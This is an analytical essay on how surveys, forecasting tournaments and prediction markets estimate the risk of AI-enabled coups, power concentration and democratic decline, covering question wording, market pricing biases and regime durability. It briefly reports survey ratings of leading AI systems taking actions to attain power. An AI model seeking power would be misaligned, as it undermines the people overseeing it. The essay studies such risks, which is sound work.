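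In its main probability questions, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions, which differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Cause of the outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
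| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

AI Impacts showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years, rather than how likely it was. For the scenario in which "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", as quoted in TIME (2024), 73 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might worry about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't distinguish between these reasons. A researcher who thinks the scenario has a 2 per cent chance and one who thinks it is certain could both have chosen "extreme".

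Even a probability for this scenario would not have helped much in estimating the risk of a coup, because the rulers in it are already authoritarian. Some governments also already use AI to police their populations, so a respondent who took the scenario literally could have answered 100 per cent.

Some respondents may have counted a permanent world dictatorship when answering the extinction questions, since it would disempower nearly everyone. Others may have left it out because the dictator would be human, so the human species would still hold power. Comparing the first two rows of the table doesn't settle which reading respondents used. The first version covers every way in which AI advances could lead to the outcome, while the second covers only loss of control over AI. Subtracting the second mean from the first should therefore give the probability of all the other ways, including a small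 group using AI to disempower everyone else. But the result is minus 3.2 percentage points, and a probability can't be negative. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause probably raised the second mean by making the outcome easier to imagine.

A broader question has the same problem. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects on humanity. One category was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a permanent dictatorship could reasonably count as extremely bad too. The mean for this category was 9 per cent, below the means for extinction and disempowerment alone, so we can't infer from it how much probability respondents gave to other terrible futures.

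AI Impacts asked how likely AI systems themselves are to seek power. Respondents rated the chance that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business publication Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that replies came from about 10 per cent of the 19,874 addresses, and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen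 by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

Respondents were again concerned about authoritarian control of the population, one of a group of scenarios that 69 to 72 per cent rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the probabilities they had given were for the danger from AI itself. The higher figure doesn't mean they considered authoritarian control more likely to end in catastrophe, since many may have had ordinary surveillance in mind.

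The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them before Forethought published its April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, and many may never have considered such coups in detail.

The wording of a survey question also affects which dangers respondents mention. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent when asked directly can still name something else as their main concern. For the same reason, answers to an open question would be weak evidence about how many researchers expect coups.

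### A catastrophe measured in deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions.

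The tournament defined a catastrophe by a number of deaths, which is far easier to check than whether "a few people hold most of the power". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives that number as 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. A dictator who took over the whole world without killing anyone would not cause a catastrophe by this definition, however long the regime lasted. If the takeover started a war that killed 900 million people, it would count, but the forecast would contain no information about who won.

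*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Domain experts gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9 and 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 per cent for domain experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters, a proportionally wider gap. Saeri and colleagues cite the 3 per cent as the forecasters' estimate, without mentioning that the superforecasters, who have the better forecasting record, gave a number about eight times lower.

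The organisers hoped that discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts would contribute knowledge, the superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and prizes would encourage both to take the task seriously. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported large disagreements and "minimal convergence". Vague definitions can't explain much of this, because the meaning of extinction is clear. A tournament on oligarchy would face the same sort of disagreement about the future, as well as disagreement about what oligarchy is.

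The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* used a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction and very low self-reported well-being. A dictatorship that made people miserable could count under that definition, but Hadshar's comfortable oligarchy, where people keep getting richer while their votes stop mattering, would not.

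Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. The answers varied by a factor of nearly a million across the different ways of asking. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a survey about permanent totalitarianism, which Clare estimated at 0.3 per cent, could have the same problem if its respondents had never thought about the question.

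### Authoritarian states among the largest economies

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the general public since 2025. Some of its questions relate only indirectly to who will hold power. For example, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts of technology companies' valuations. A later wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about political regimes.

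In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be "authoritarian" by 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two currently are, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected roughly the same number in 2040.

Experts also answered assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert then gave about a 25 per cent chance that the count would reach four or more, and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. The Institute interprets a count of four as two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

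The 25 per cent alone doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. The forecast without any assumption about AI is a median count of two, which is compatible with a substantial chance of four. Working out how much difference rapid progress makes would require the chance of four or more under slow progress, which the Institute's summary doesn't give. The summary does give both figures for deaths. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

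The regime forecast can be turned into a risk for a single country under some strong assumptions: that China and Russia stay authoritarian and in the top ten, that the eight democracies all face the same risk, and that what happens in one doesn't affect the others. A 25 per cent chance of losing at least two democracies then requires a risk of about 12 per cent for each. That risk also implies a 6 per cent chance of losing at least three, close to the panel's 5 per cent.

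That is slightly higher than Davidson's 10 per cent for the United States over 30 years, and it covers only about 14 years. It is also well above the 4 per cent over 30 years that Laplace's rule gives for rich democracies. But the eight countries don't face equal risks, so the figure for the United States alone could be much lower or higher. The panel also considered every route to authoritarian rule, including ordinary democratic backsliding without AI, whereas Davidson was estimating AI-enabled coups.

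The event is narrower than Davidson's in other ways. The Democracy Index has a "hybrid regime" category between democracy and authoritarianism, so a country could lose much of its democracy and still not count. A coup that failed after three years might not affect the count in 2040. But if the question refers to the ten largest economies of 2040 instead of today's ten, the count could rise because an authoritarian country had grown richer, even if no democracy had fallen.

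It would be useful to multiply the 25 per cent by the chance of rapid progress, but the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), does not measure that chance. The report originally gave the rapid scenario a probability of 23 per cent by 2030, and a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, records the later correction. The Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and their average answer was 23 per cent. An expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree, so multiplying 23 per cent by 25 per cent, to get about 6 per cent, does not give a meaningful probability.

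### What the 18 per cent for power centralisation covers

Saeri and colleagues come closest to asking for a probability of power concentration itself. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks from AI, including "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and each participant rated only the risks within their expertise.

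The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and an 11 per cent chance if they add practical, affordable ones. They gave AI misalignment similar chances, of about 17 and 9 per cent. When all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice.

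The study's 18 per cent within five years and Davidson's 10 per cent within thirty are probabilities of different things. The study's scale counted several kinds of harm as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A hundred billion dollars is about a tenth of 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. An expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge their customers on a huge scale could therefore have given a high probability while considering a dictatorship almost impossible. The description of the risk encouraged this reading, because it mentions unequal benefits and growing inequality but not coups or the end of elections.

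Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and that authoritarian lock-in might be better equated with 100 million deaths than with one million. They chose the best scale they could find for comparing very different harms, and it may work well enough for ranking 24 risks. But to work out the chance of lock-in from the 18 per cent, we would need to know how each expert divided their estimate among the possible harms.

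The 18 per cent is also a mean, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 25. A few very high estimates can raise a mean far above the median, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the mean was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5. Caplan, Clare and Davidson each gave one person's estimate, so it would be fairer to compare theirs with the Delphi study's median, which may have been well below 18.

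### Who is an expert on both AI and politics?

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI. These limits matter somewhat for forecasts of extinction and much more for forecasts of coups. An AI researcher may have a good idea of when AI could replace a soldier, but no special knowledge of whether a general would obey an unlawful order.

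Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists in the United States, regularly asks colleagues to rate the health of American democracy from 0 to 100 and to estimate the chances of particular political events in the near future. The group can later compare these forecasts with what happened and learn whether the experts were too gloomy, which nobody can yet do for forecasts about 2100. But the surveys concern present-day institutions, and a political scientist who is well calibrated about next year's elections may be a poor judge of an army run by AI.

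The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of economists whether AI is likely to be an industry "dominated by a handful of players". They could agree or disagree and state their confidence, but did not give a probability. Even if they all agreed, that would not show whether a dominant company could use its position to control a government.

People inside the leading AI companies know most about who can use the best systems and who checks them. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few of them, because their employers publish less and less research at the venues AI Impacts samples from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reached some of them by interviewing 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Power concentration and AI progress speeding up out of public view were among the concerns they raised most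 often. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. That supports Forethought's worry about exclusive access, although 25 hand-picked people can't represent the field. Company employees are also in an awkward position to judge these risks, because some of the scenarios involve their own bosses plotting to take power.

Asking a mixed panel for one overall probability can hide what each group knows. In an invented example, an AI researcher gives a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace an army arrives by 2040, and a 4 per cent chance of a coup if it does. A political scientist gives 10 per cent and 20 per cent for the same two questions. Both overall estimates come to 2 per cent, so a survey that recorded only those would show perfect agreement. Combining the AI researcher's 50 per cent for the technology with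 the political scientist's 20 per cent for a coup gives 10 per cent.

A survey could therefore put the first question to AI researchers and the second to political scientists, who would be given a detailed description of the AI to assume. LEAP's question about rapid progress already resembles the second part. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists computer scientists, economists and technologists as its experts, so specialists in coups and democratic breakdown may have had little influence on the median answer.

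## How have forecasting platforms posed the question?

Forecasting platforms avoid two limits of expert surveys, since anyone can answer and people can revise their answers whenever the news changes. On Metaculus, members state probabilities without betting money. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores members once the outcome is known. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A price of 20 cents for a share that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 20 per cent. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

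### Democracy after AGI

*Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024), by the Metaculus user will_aldred, is the question whose title comes closest to the fear of lost democracy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that assume AGI hasn't caused human extinction unless otherwise stated. In October 2024, the democracy question had 31 forecasts, with a median of 13.5 per cent and a middle half from 8.1 to 33.7. By November 2025, it had 36 forecasters, with a median of 13 per cent and a narrower middle half, from 8.2 to 25.3.

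The forecasters' 13 per cent is an estimate of a quantity, probably the share of the world's people who will live in liberal democracies, rather than the chance that democracy survives AGI. A related question on Metaculus put the number of people living in liberal democracies in 2023 at 1.047 billion, which is also about 13 per cent of the world's population. If the forecast does refer to that share, the median forecaster expects AGI to leave the extent of liberal democracy almost unchanged.

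The same median is compatible with a serious fear of dictatorship. A quarter of the combined forecast lies below 8.2 per cent, and that quarter could consist mostly of futures in which democracy declines in one or two large countries, or mostly of ones in which it has vanished. Ordinary politics also affects the answer, without any AGI. If the question relies on V-Dem's categories, the downgrading of the United States removed about 340 million people from the total, or roughly four percentage points.

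Few people have answered the democracy question. As of July 2026, about ten times as many forecasters (357) had answered a Metaculus question about how long it will take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence.

### Companies, coups and world government

Other Metaculus questions are closer to particular kinds of power concentration. In *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), also by will_aldred, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6 per cent in November 2025, down from 10 per cent in an earlier Metaculus count (2024). Forecasters also gave a 6 per cent chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. A company that secretly controlled a government's army might not count as a military power, because the army would still officially belong to the government.

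Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* sets a clear threshold for world dominance. A democratic world federation would meet it, but not a dictator with 79 per cent of the economy. In December 2024 the median of the question's 145 forecasters was 6 per cent, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2 to 16.7 per cent. Caplan gave a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism if the number of countries fell to one. Multiplying his figure by the Metaculus median gives 1.5 per cent, but this mixes a forecast for this century with a judgment about the next thousand years.

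Questions about entrenchment are rarer. Arkhos's question, *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*, set a deadline of 2100. In December 2024, the median of 23 forecasts was 25 per cent. If the party lasted until then, it would have governed for about 150 years, which is far from permanent.

In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' question about ordinary coups, *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, gave the United States 2 per cent and Haiti 69 per cent. At a constant rate, the American figure would be 4 per cent over 30 years instead of 15, well below Davidson's 10 per cent. The two estimates may not cover the same events, because Davidson includes executive coups. Forecasters gave South Korea 1 per cent, the same as Finland, although the South Korean president had declared martial law in December 2024. Perhaps they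 didn't count executive coups, or perhaps the failure of that attempt reassured them.

### Two definitions of American decline

Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* uses the wording of a Metaculus question. The answer is Yes if at least two of these six things happen before 2100:

- suspension or abolition of the Constitution for more than 365 days;
- suspension or abolition of Congress or the Supreme Court for more than 365 days;
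- suspension or abolition of presidential term limits, for any length of time;
- a new power for the president to pass laws without the consent of Congress;
- a rating of "Not Free" from Freedom House or "Authoritarian Regime" from the Economist Intelligence Unit;
- classification as a one-party state, according to Wikipedia.

If the states lawfully repealed the term-limit amendment and another amendment let the president legislate during emergencies, those changes would meet two of the six criteria, even if elections remained free and the president lost the next one. But the oligarchy Hadshar describes leaves the formal institutions in place, so it might meet none of them.

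Manifold's price for this question was 31 per cent in May 2025 and 26 per cent that November. Only 14 people had traded, so the change may reflect one person's opinion.

Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* has a stricter test of decline. In January 2025 its 66 forecasters gave the United States an 82.4 per cent chance of remaining a liberal democracy without interruption until 2030, 73 per cent until 2040 and 60 per cent until 2050. V-Dem announced its downgrade of the country on 17 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). If the question follows V-Dem, the 2025 data behind the downgrade have already settled the answer as No for all three dates, because "continuously" means that a later recovery would not count.

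The forecasters had given that outcome a 17.6 per cent probability by 2030, and events with that probability happen fairly often. But the downgrade had nothing to do with an AI-enabled coup, so anyone who had used the 60 per cent to measure how safe American democracy was from AI would have learned little from the result.

### One country, from 3 to 48 per cent

The forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) collected forecasts for the United States on 8 October 2025. A follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), updated them on 5 March 2026. The last row below uses a later price from Manifold because the follow-up's figures for that question look wrong.

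| Outcome | Platform | Deadline | October 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump stays in power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | Early 2029 | 3% | 3% (March 2026) |
| The Economist's index no longer classes the US as a democracy | Metaculus | Before 2030 | 25% | 17% (March 2026) |
| The US is not a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, according to V-Dem | Manifold | Early 2029 | 39% | 60% (March 2026) |
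| "The end of Democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 2029 | 48% | 42% (May 2026) |

The deadlines differ by a year at most, which can't explain the gap between 3 and 48 per cent. Most of the gap comes from what counts as a yes to each question. For example, a president could leave office on time after weakening the courts and the press so much that the country was no longer a democracy.

Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?*, with 546 traders, has the longest criteria of the four. Its creator requires a fundamental change towards something like dictatorship or oligarchy, and normally also declarations by two major news organisations that democracy as Americans know it has ended. The president ignoring an important Supreme Court order could count, but not if he backs down or Congress removes him. In February 2025 the creator added that gradual decline would also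 count if two of four international democracy ratings dropped by a large amount.

Readers wouldn't expect some of the later rules from the title alone. If Trump dies or leaves office before the criteria are met, the answer is No, even if his successor ends democracy a month later. If the Constitution is lawfully amended to let him run again and he becomes the nominee, the answer is Yes. In the comments on the October post, a former top trader on Manifold disagreed with the amendment rule, because he didn't consider a third term undemocratic if Trump followed the proper procedures and won fairly. He proposed asking whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without an amendment, and expected odds below 5 per cent.

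Platforms can also disagree about almost the same question. In October 2025, Metaculus put the chance of the United States losing its democratic status on the Economist's index at 25 per cent, while Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States*, which had 20 traders, put it at 18 per cent.

The index runs from 0 to 10, and the American score had stayed between about 7.8 and 8.2 for nearly twenty years. Small changes in the threshold change the forecast a lot. The Kalshi prices below come from PredictMarketCap's *Will the US fall below 7.80 during the Trump Administration* (2026), and the figure for a score below 7 comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index*.

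| American score | Platform and date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.75 in any year from 2025 to 2028 | Kalshi, March 2026 | 96% |
| Below 7.60, same years | Kalshi, March 2026 | 77% |
| Below 7.50, same years | Kalshi, March 2026 | 66% |
| Below 7.00 by 2040 | Metaculus, January 2025 | 30% |
| No longer a democracy (6.00 or below) before 2030 | Metaculus, March 2026 | 17% |

A writer could alarm readers by quoting the 96 per cent as the chance of "democratic decline", or reassure them by quoting the 17 per cent. In August 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) expected a score of 7.37 for 2026, which is well below the historical range but still in the index's category of flawed democracies.

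### Thirty-nine smaller questions

Metaculus and Bright Line Watch asked many specific questions to avoid relying on one vague one. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) announced their U.S. Democracy Threat Index that October, and a forecasting tournament based on it began in December. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* lists 39 indicators in six areas, including elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each indicator has one question about 2025–2026 and another about 2027–2028, and the index is the average of the forecast probabilities.

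Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 per cent in late 2025 and then settled at 39 per cent. This average means that forecasters expect about 15 of the index's 39 events to happen, not that democracy has a 39 per cent chance of ending. The average would be the same if 15 events were certain and the rest impossible. It would also be the same if there were a 39 per cent chance that all the events would happen together and otherwise none would, which would be far more dangerous.

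The events also differ in seriousness. Forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president would receive pardons or commutations in 2027–2028. Forecasts for a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, ranged from 4 to 11 per cent across experts, Metaculus and AI systems. Both events count equally in the average. Bright Line Watch's list of principles covers political opponents, judges, journalists and the armed forces, but has no category for control of AI.

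Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 events had occurred between 2025 and August 2026, four of them before the tournament started. The five events that forecasters rated most likely all occurred, but so did two to which they had given only 13 and 7 per cent.

The 7 per cent forecast shows that forecasters can be wrong about what has already happened. The question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January 2026, soon enough after leaving active duty to meet the criteria. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, pointed this out while the human forecast was still 7 per cent. Metaculus also had to annul a question about company mergers, because its criteria misstated the roles of two government agencies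 and depended on information that isn't public. It resolved another question, about military deployments in American cities, by mistake, then annulled it and started again.

Disagreements about wording were common. For 2025–2026, the correlation between Metaculus's forecasts and the median of three AI systems was only 0.30, and many of the largest gaps were over whether a past event met the criteria. For 2027–2028, where nothing had happened yet, the correlation was 0.88.

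Choosing the questions can also introduce bias. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a bribery question that counts spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president. Leaving out cryptocurrency would hide a form of corruption so far associated with Republicans, but including it could look like a search for Republican offences. He thought it hard to conclude much from comparisons with earlier years, because people wrote the questions in 2025 with that year's dangers in mind.

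Even a carefully written list can miss a new method. One Astral Codex Ten reader mentioned Ekrem İmamoğlu, an opponent of the Turkish president, whose university cancelled his diploma. Turkish presidential candidates need a degree, so this kept him out of the race without a government order removing him from the ballot.

### Why long-term market prices can stay too high

Real-money markets have another problem with distant events. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening within four years, and could earn 4 per cent a year in a savings account. The trader can bet against it by buying a No share, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. If the Yes price is *q*, the No share costs about 1 − *q*, and the trader expects it to pay 99 cents on average.

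Over four years, a dollar in the savings account would grow to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17. Buying the No share is worthwhile only if 0.99/(1 − *q*) is at least 1.17, which requires *q* to be at least about 15 per cent. At a price of 5 per cent, the trader would spend 95 cents and expect a profit of only about 4 cents over the four years. If a few buyers with higher estimates push the price up to 10 per cent, traders who believe the probability is 1 per cent have no financial reason to bring it down.

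| Years until the market closes | Lowest price at which a trader who believes 1% would bet against the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 69% |

A market on an AI-enabled coup within thirty years, the period in Davidson's estimate, would therefore be nearly useless for detecting small risks unless it paid interest. Prices for very likely events can also be too low. An event with a 99 per cent chance of happening in four years could stay priced at 85 per cent, because buying a Yes share for more than that would earn less than the savings account.

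The March 2026 post describes a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen that found this pattern in 1,787 markets on the former platform Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before a market closed. With more than 100 days to go, unlikely events tended to be overpriced and likely ones underpriced, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Paying interest on the money tied up in bets largely removes the problem. Polymarket introduced a 4 per cent yield on long-term political positions in September 2025. If traders could earn about the same elsewhere, someone who thinks an event has a 1 per cent chance will bet against it at any price noticeably above 1 per cent. A commenter gave Kalshi's rate as 3.25 per cent. At that rate, if traders could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, the same person would bet against an event four years away at prices above about 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent without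 interest.

Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters don't tie up any money. A member who believes 1 per cent can enter 1 per cent even if everyone else says 15. But the reward for doing so is still remote, because a question about 2100 won't be scored for decades. Manifold is in between. Its players can't spend their play money elsewhere, but money in a long bet is unavailable for other bets on the site, and for a long time Manifold offered loans to ease this.

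Real-money prices could also be too low, because a trader who correctly predicts a dictatorship might never collect. The new government could close the platform, freeze accounts or make the winnings worthless. The interest effect and the fear of not collecting push the price in opposite directions, and the price alone doesn't show which is stronger.

### Do markets underrate democratic decline?

The March 2026 post argued that they do, and that people should give more weight to experts. Its evidence was that the median market moved only 3 percentage points in five months, while experts' rating of American democracy fell 14 points on a 100-point scale.

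The experts' rating fell before the first market snapshot. By Bright Line Watch's own figures, it dropped from 67 to 53 between November 2024 and April 2025. During the period that the post compares, from October 2025 to March 2026, it rose from about 54 to 57. So when Metaculus forecasters lowered the chance that the Economist's index would stop classing the United States as a democracy, they moved in the same direction as the experts.

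A critic who replied to the post also objected that a change in probability and a change on a 100-point rating scale are different things, with no reason to be the same size. The critic pointed out that if the interest problem makes unlikely events too expensive, a low market price for the end of democracy would be too high, the opposite of the post's conclusion. The post gave the Manifold price for "the end of Democracy as we know it" as 26 per cent in October 2025, but the original post had recorded 48 per cent, and the critic remembered a price in the forties.

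Experts may have their own bias. Bright Line Watch found that experts had been too pessimistic in the past, and it now adjusts their forecasts downward before comparing them with others. An expert can know much more than a trader about Hungary or Turkey and still overestimate how often American politicians will go through with an attack on democratic institutions.

### When the regime controls the judge

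Someone has to decide the answer to a forecasting question, and a new ruler might control that person. The creator of Manifold's "end of Democracy" question planned for this. A fall to 140th place or lower in the country ranking by Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation based in France, would settle the question. No declaration would be needed from American news organisations, which might no longer be free to make one. The creator also noted that Freedom House is based in the United States and has received federal funding, so the government could pressure it over its rating. Requiring large falls in two of four ratings limits the damage if one organisation gives in.

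In the comments on Manifold's *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, which stood at 6 per cent for 2034, one trader half-jokingly argued for betting No because he expected that the Economist's index, if published in a fascist country, would describe that country as democratic. A rational trader predicts what the judge will announce. If there is a 20 per cent chance that democracy ends, and a new regime would have a 25 per cent chance of preventing an honest verdict, the trader should value a Yes share at 15 cents. Anyone who reads that price as the risk to democracy will underestimate the risk by a quarter.

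Using judges in other countries helps with questions about a coup in one state. It helps much less if a regime dominates the world or AI systems filter what foreign experts can learn. The bias would therefore be largest for the outcomes that people concerned about AI-enabled power concentration fear most.

Other people might try to influence the forecast itself. Alexander imagined a hundred Democrats joining Metaculus to give the most pessimistic answers they could. A median resists extreme answers better than an average does, but one question he cited had only 86 forecasters, so a hundred coordinated newcomers could have controlled its median. In a real-money market, other traders would profit by betting against them, if the question closed soon enough to make it worthwhile.

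### Scoring forecasts without an answer

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need a judge. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If members of both groups expect the others to think carefully and answer honestly, their best prediction of the other group's median is usually their own best estimate of the truth. Organisers can pay the winners within weeks, even for a question about 2100, and a future dictator can't change the result.

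This method rewards agreement, which may not mean accuracy. An employee of an AI company who has seen evidence of a secret loyalty might put the risk of a coup at 20 per cent. If she expects the other group, which hasn't seen the evidence, to answer 3 per cent, she will earn more by answering 3. People could also converge on a published figure, such as Davidson's 10 per cent, because it is well known.

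### Conditional and short-term questions

Another approach is to divide a long forecast into steps that people can check sooner. A conditional question is about what will happen if another event occurs first, and nobody wins or loses if that first event doesn't occur.

Bright Line Watch used conditional questions to separate attempts to erode democracy from their success. Experts gave a 79 per cent chance that the Justice Department would file charges if it announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent in 2027–2028, but only a 7 per cent chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. If the president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, they gave a 60 per cent chance that it would take effect for at least a day. Clare also separated attempts from success, but several of Bright Line Watch's steps will have known outcomes within a few years, so readers can check those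 forecasts.

Respondents to a conditional question may not assume that the condition holds. Bright Line Watch suspected that both experts and AI forecasters sometimes failed to do so, and FutureSearch's written reasoning for one forecast contained this error. A conditional forecast also doesn't show that the condition would cause the outcome. Experts expected American democracy to score 49 out of 100 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins the presidency in 2028, and 72 if a Democrat wins. Part of that gap could reflect the circumstances in which each candidate would win, such as the state of the economy or the fairness of the election.

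In real-money markets, conditional questions can make the interest problem worse. In the earlier four-year example, suppose the bet counts only if a condition with a 20 per cent chance is met, and traders otherwise get their money back without interest. Someone who believes the event has a 1 per cent chance if the condition is met would then have no reason to bet against it until the price reached about 46 per cent. Forecasters also learn little from questions with rare conditions. If each of twenty questions depends on an event with a 5 per cent chance, on average only one will ever be scored.

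Questions about short-term warning signs don't need a condition. The former Manifold trader suggested asking whether at least four of ten named people, such as judges and political opponents, would be imprisoned or murdered by the end of 2028. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have picked the right names in advance in countries that have already become autocracies. A different top forecaster said he would need to see something like open defiance of the Supreme Court before putting the chance of an authoritarian takeover or coup above 5 per cent. The Threat Index already includes a similar question, on whether the president or another executive official will tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. In August 2026 Metaculus gave this a 45 per cent chance, while three AI systems gave it between 11 and 17 per cent.

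Someone still has to decide how much a warning sign should change the estimate of a coup. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 5 per cent and thinks a certain sign would appear in 80 per cent of futures with a coup and 30 per cent of those without. If the sign appears, the estimate should rise to about 12 per cent (0.04/(0.04 + 0.285)). If the forecaster instead expected the sign in 60 per cent of futures without a coup, the estimate should rise only to between 6 and 7 per cent. A platform can measure how likely the sign is and record whether it appears, but without past AI-enabled coups, the 80, 30 and 60 per cent remain guesses.

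## How do judgments about reversibility drive the numbers?

Forecasts of permanent rule, unlike forecasts of coups, require an estimate of how long the new regime would last. That depends on its exit rate, the chance per year that a regime in power ends. Nobody can measure the exit rate of a regime defended by AI systems far more capable than today's, so forecasters have to guess it. A small change in that guess can greatly change the estimated probability that the regime lasts a thousand years.

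### Small exit rates over long periods

If the exit rate *h* is the same every year, the chance that a regime lasts *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

| Exit rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a regime's annual chance of ending from 2 to 0.01 per cent makes the regime seven or eight times as likely to last a century, but more than 500 million times as likely to last a millennium.

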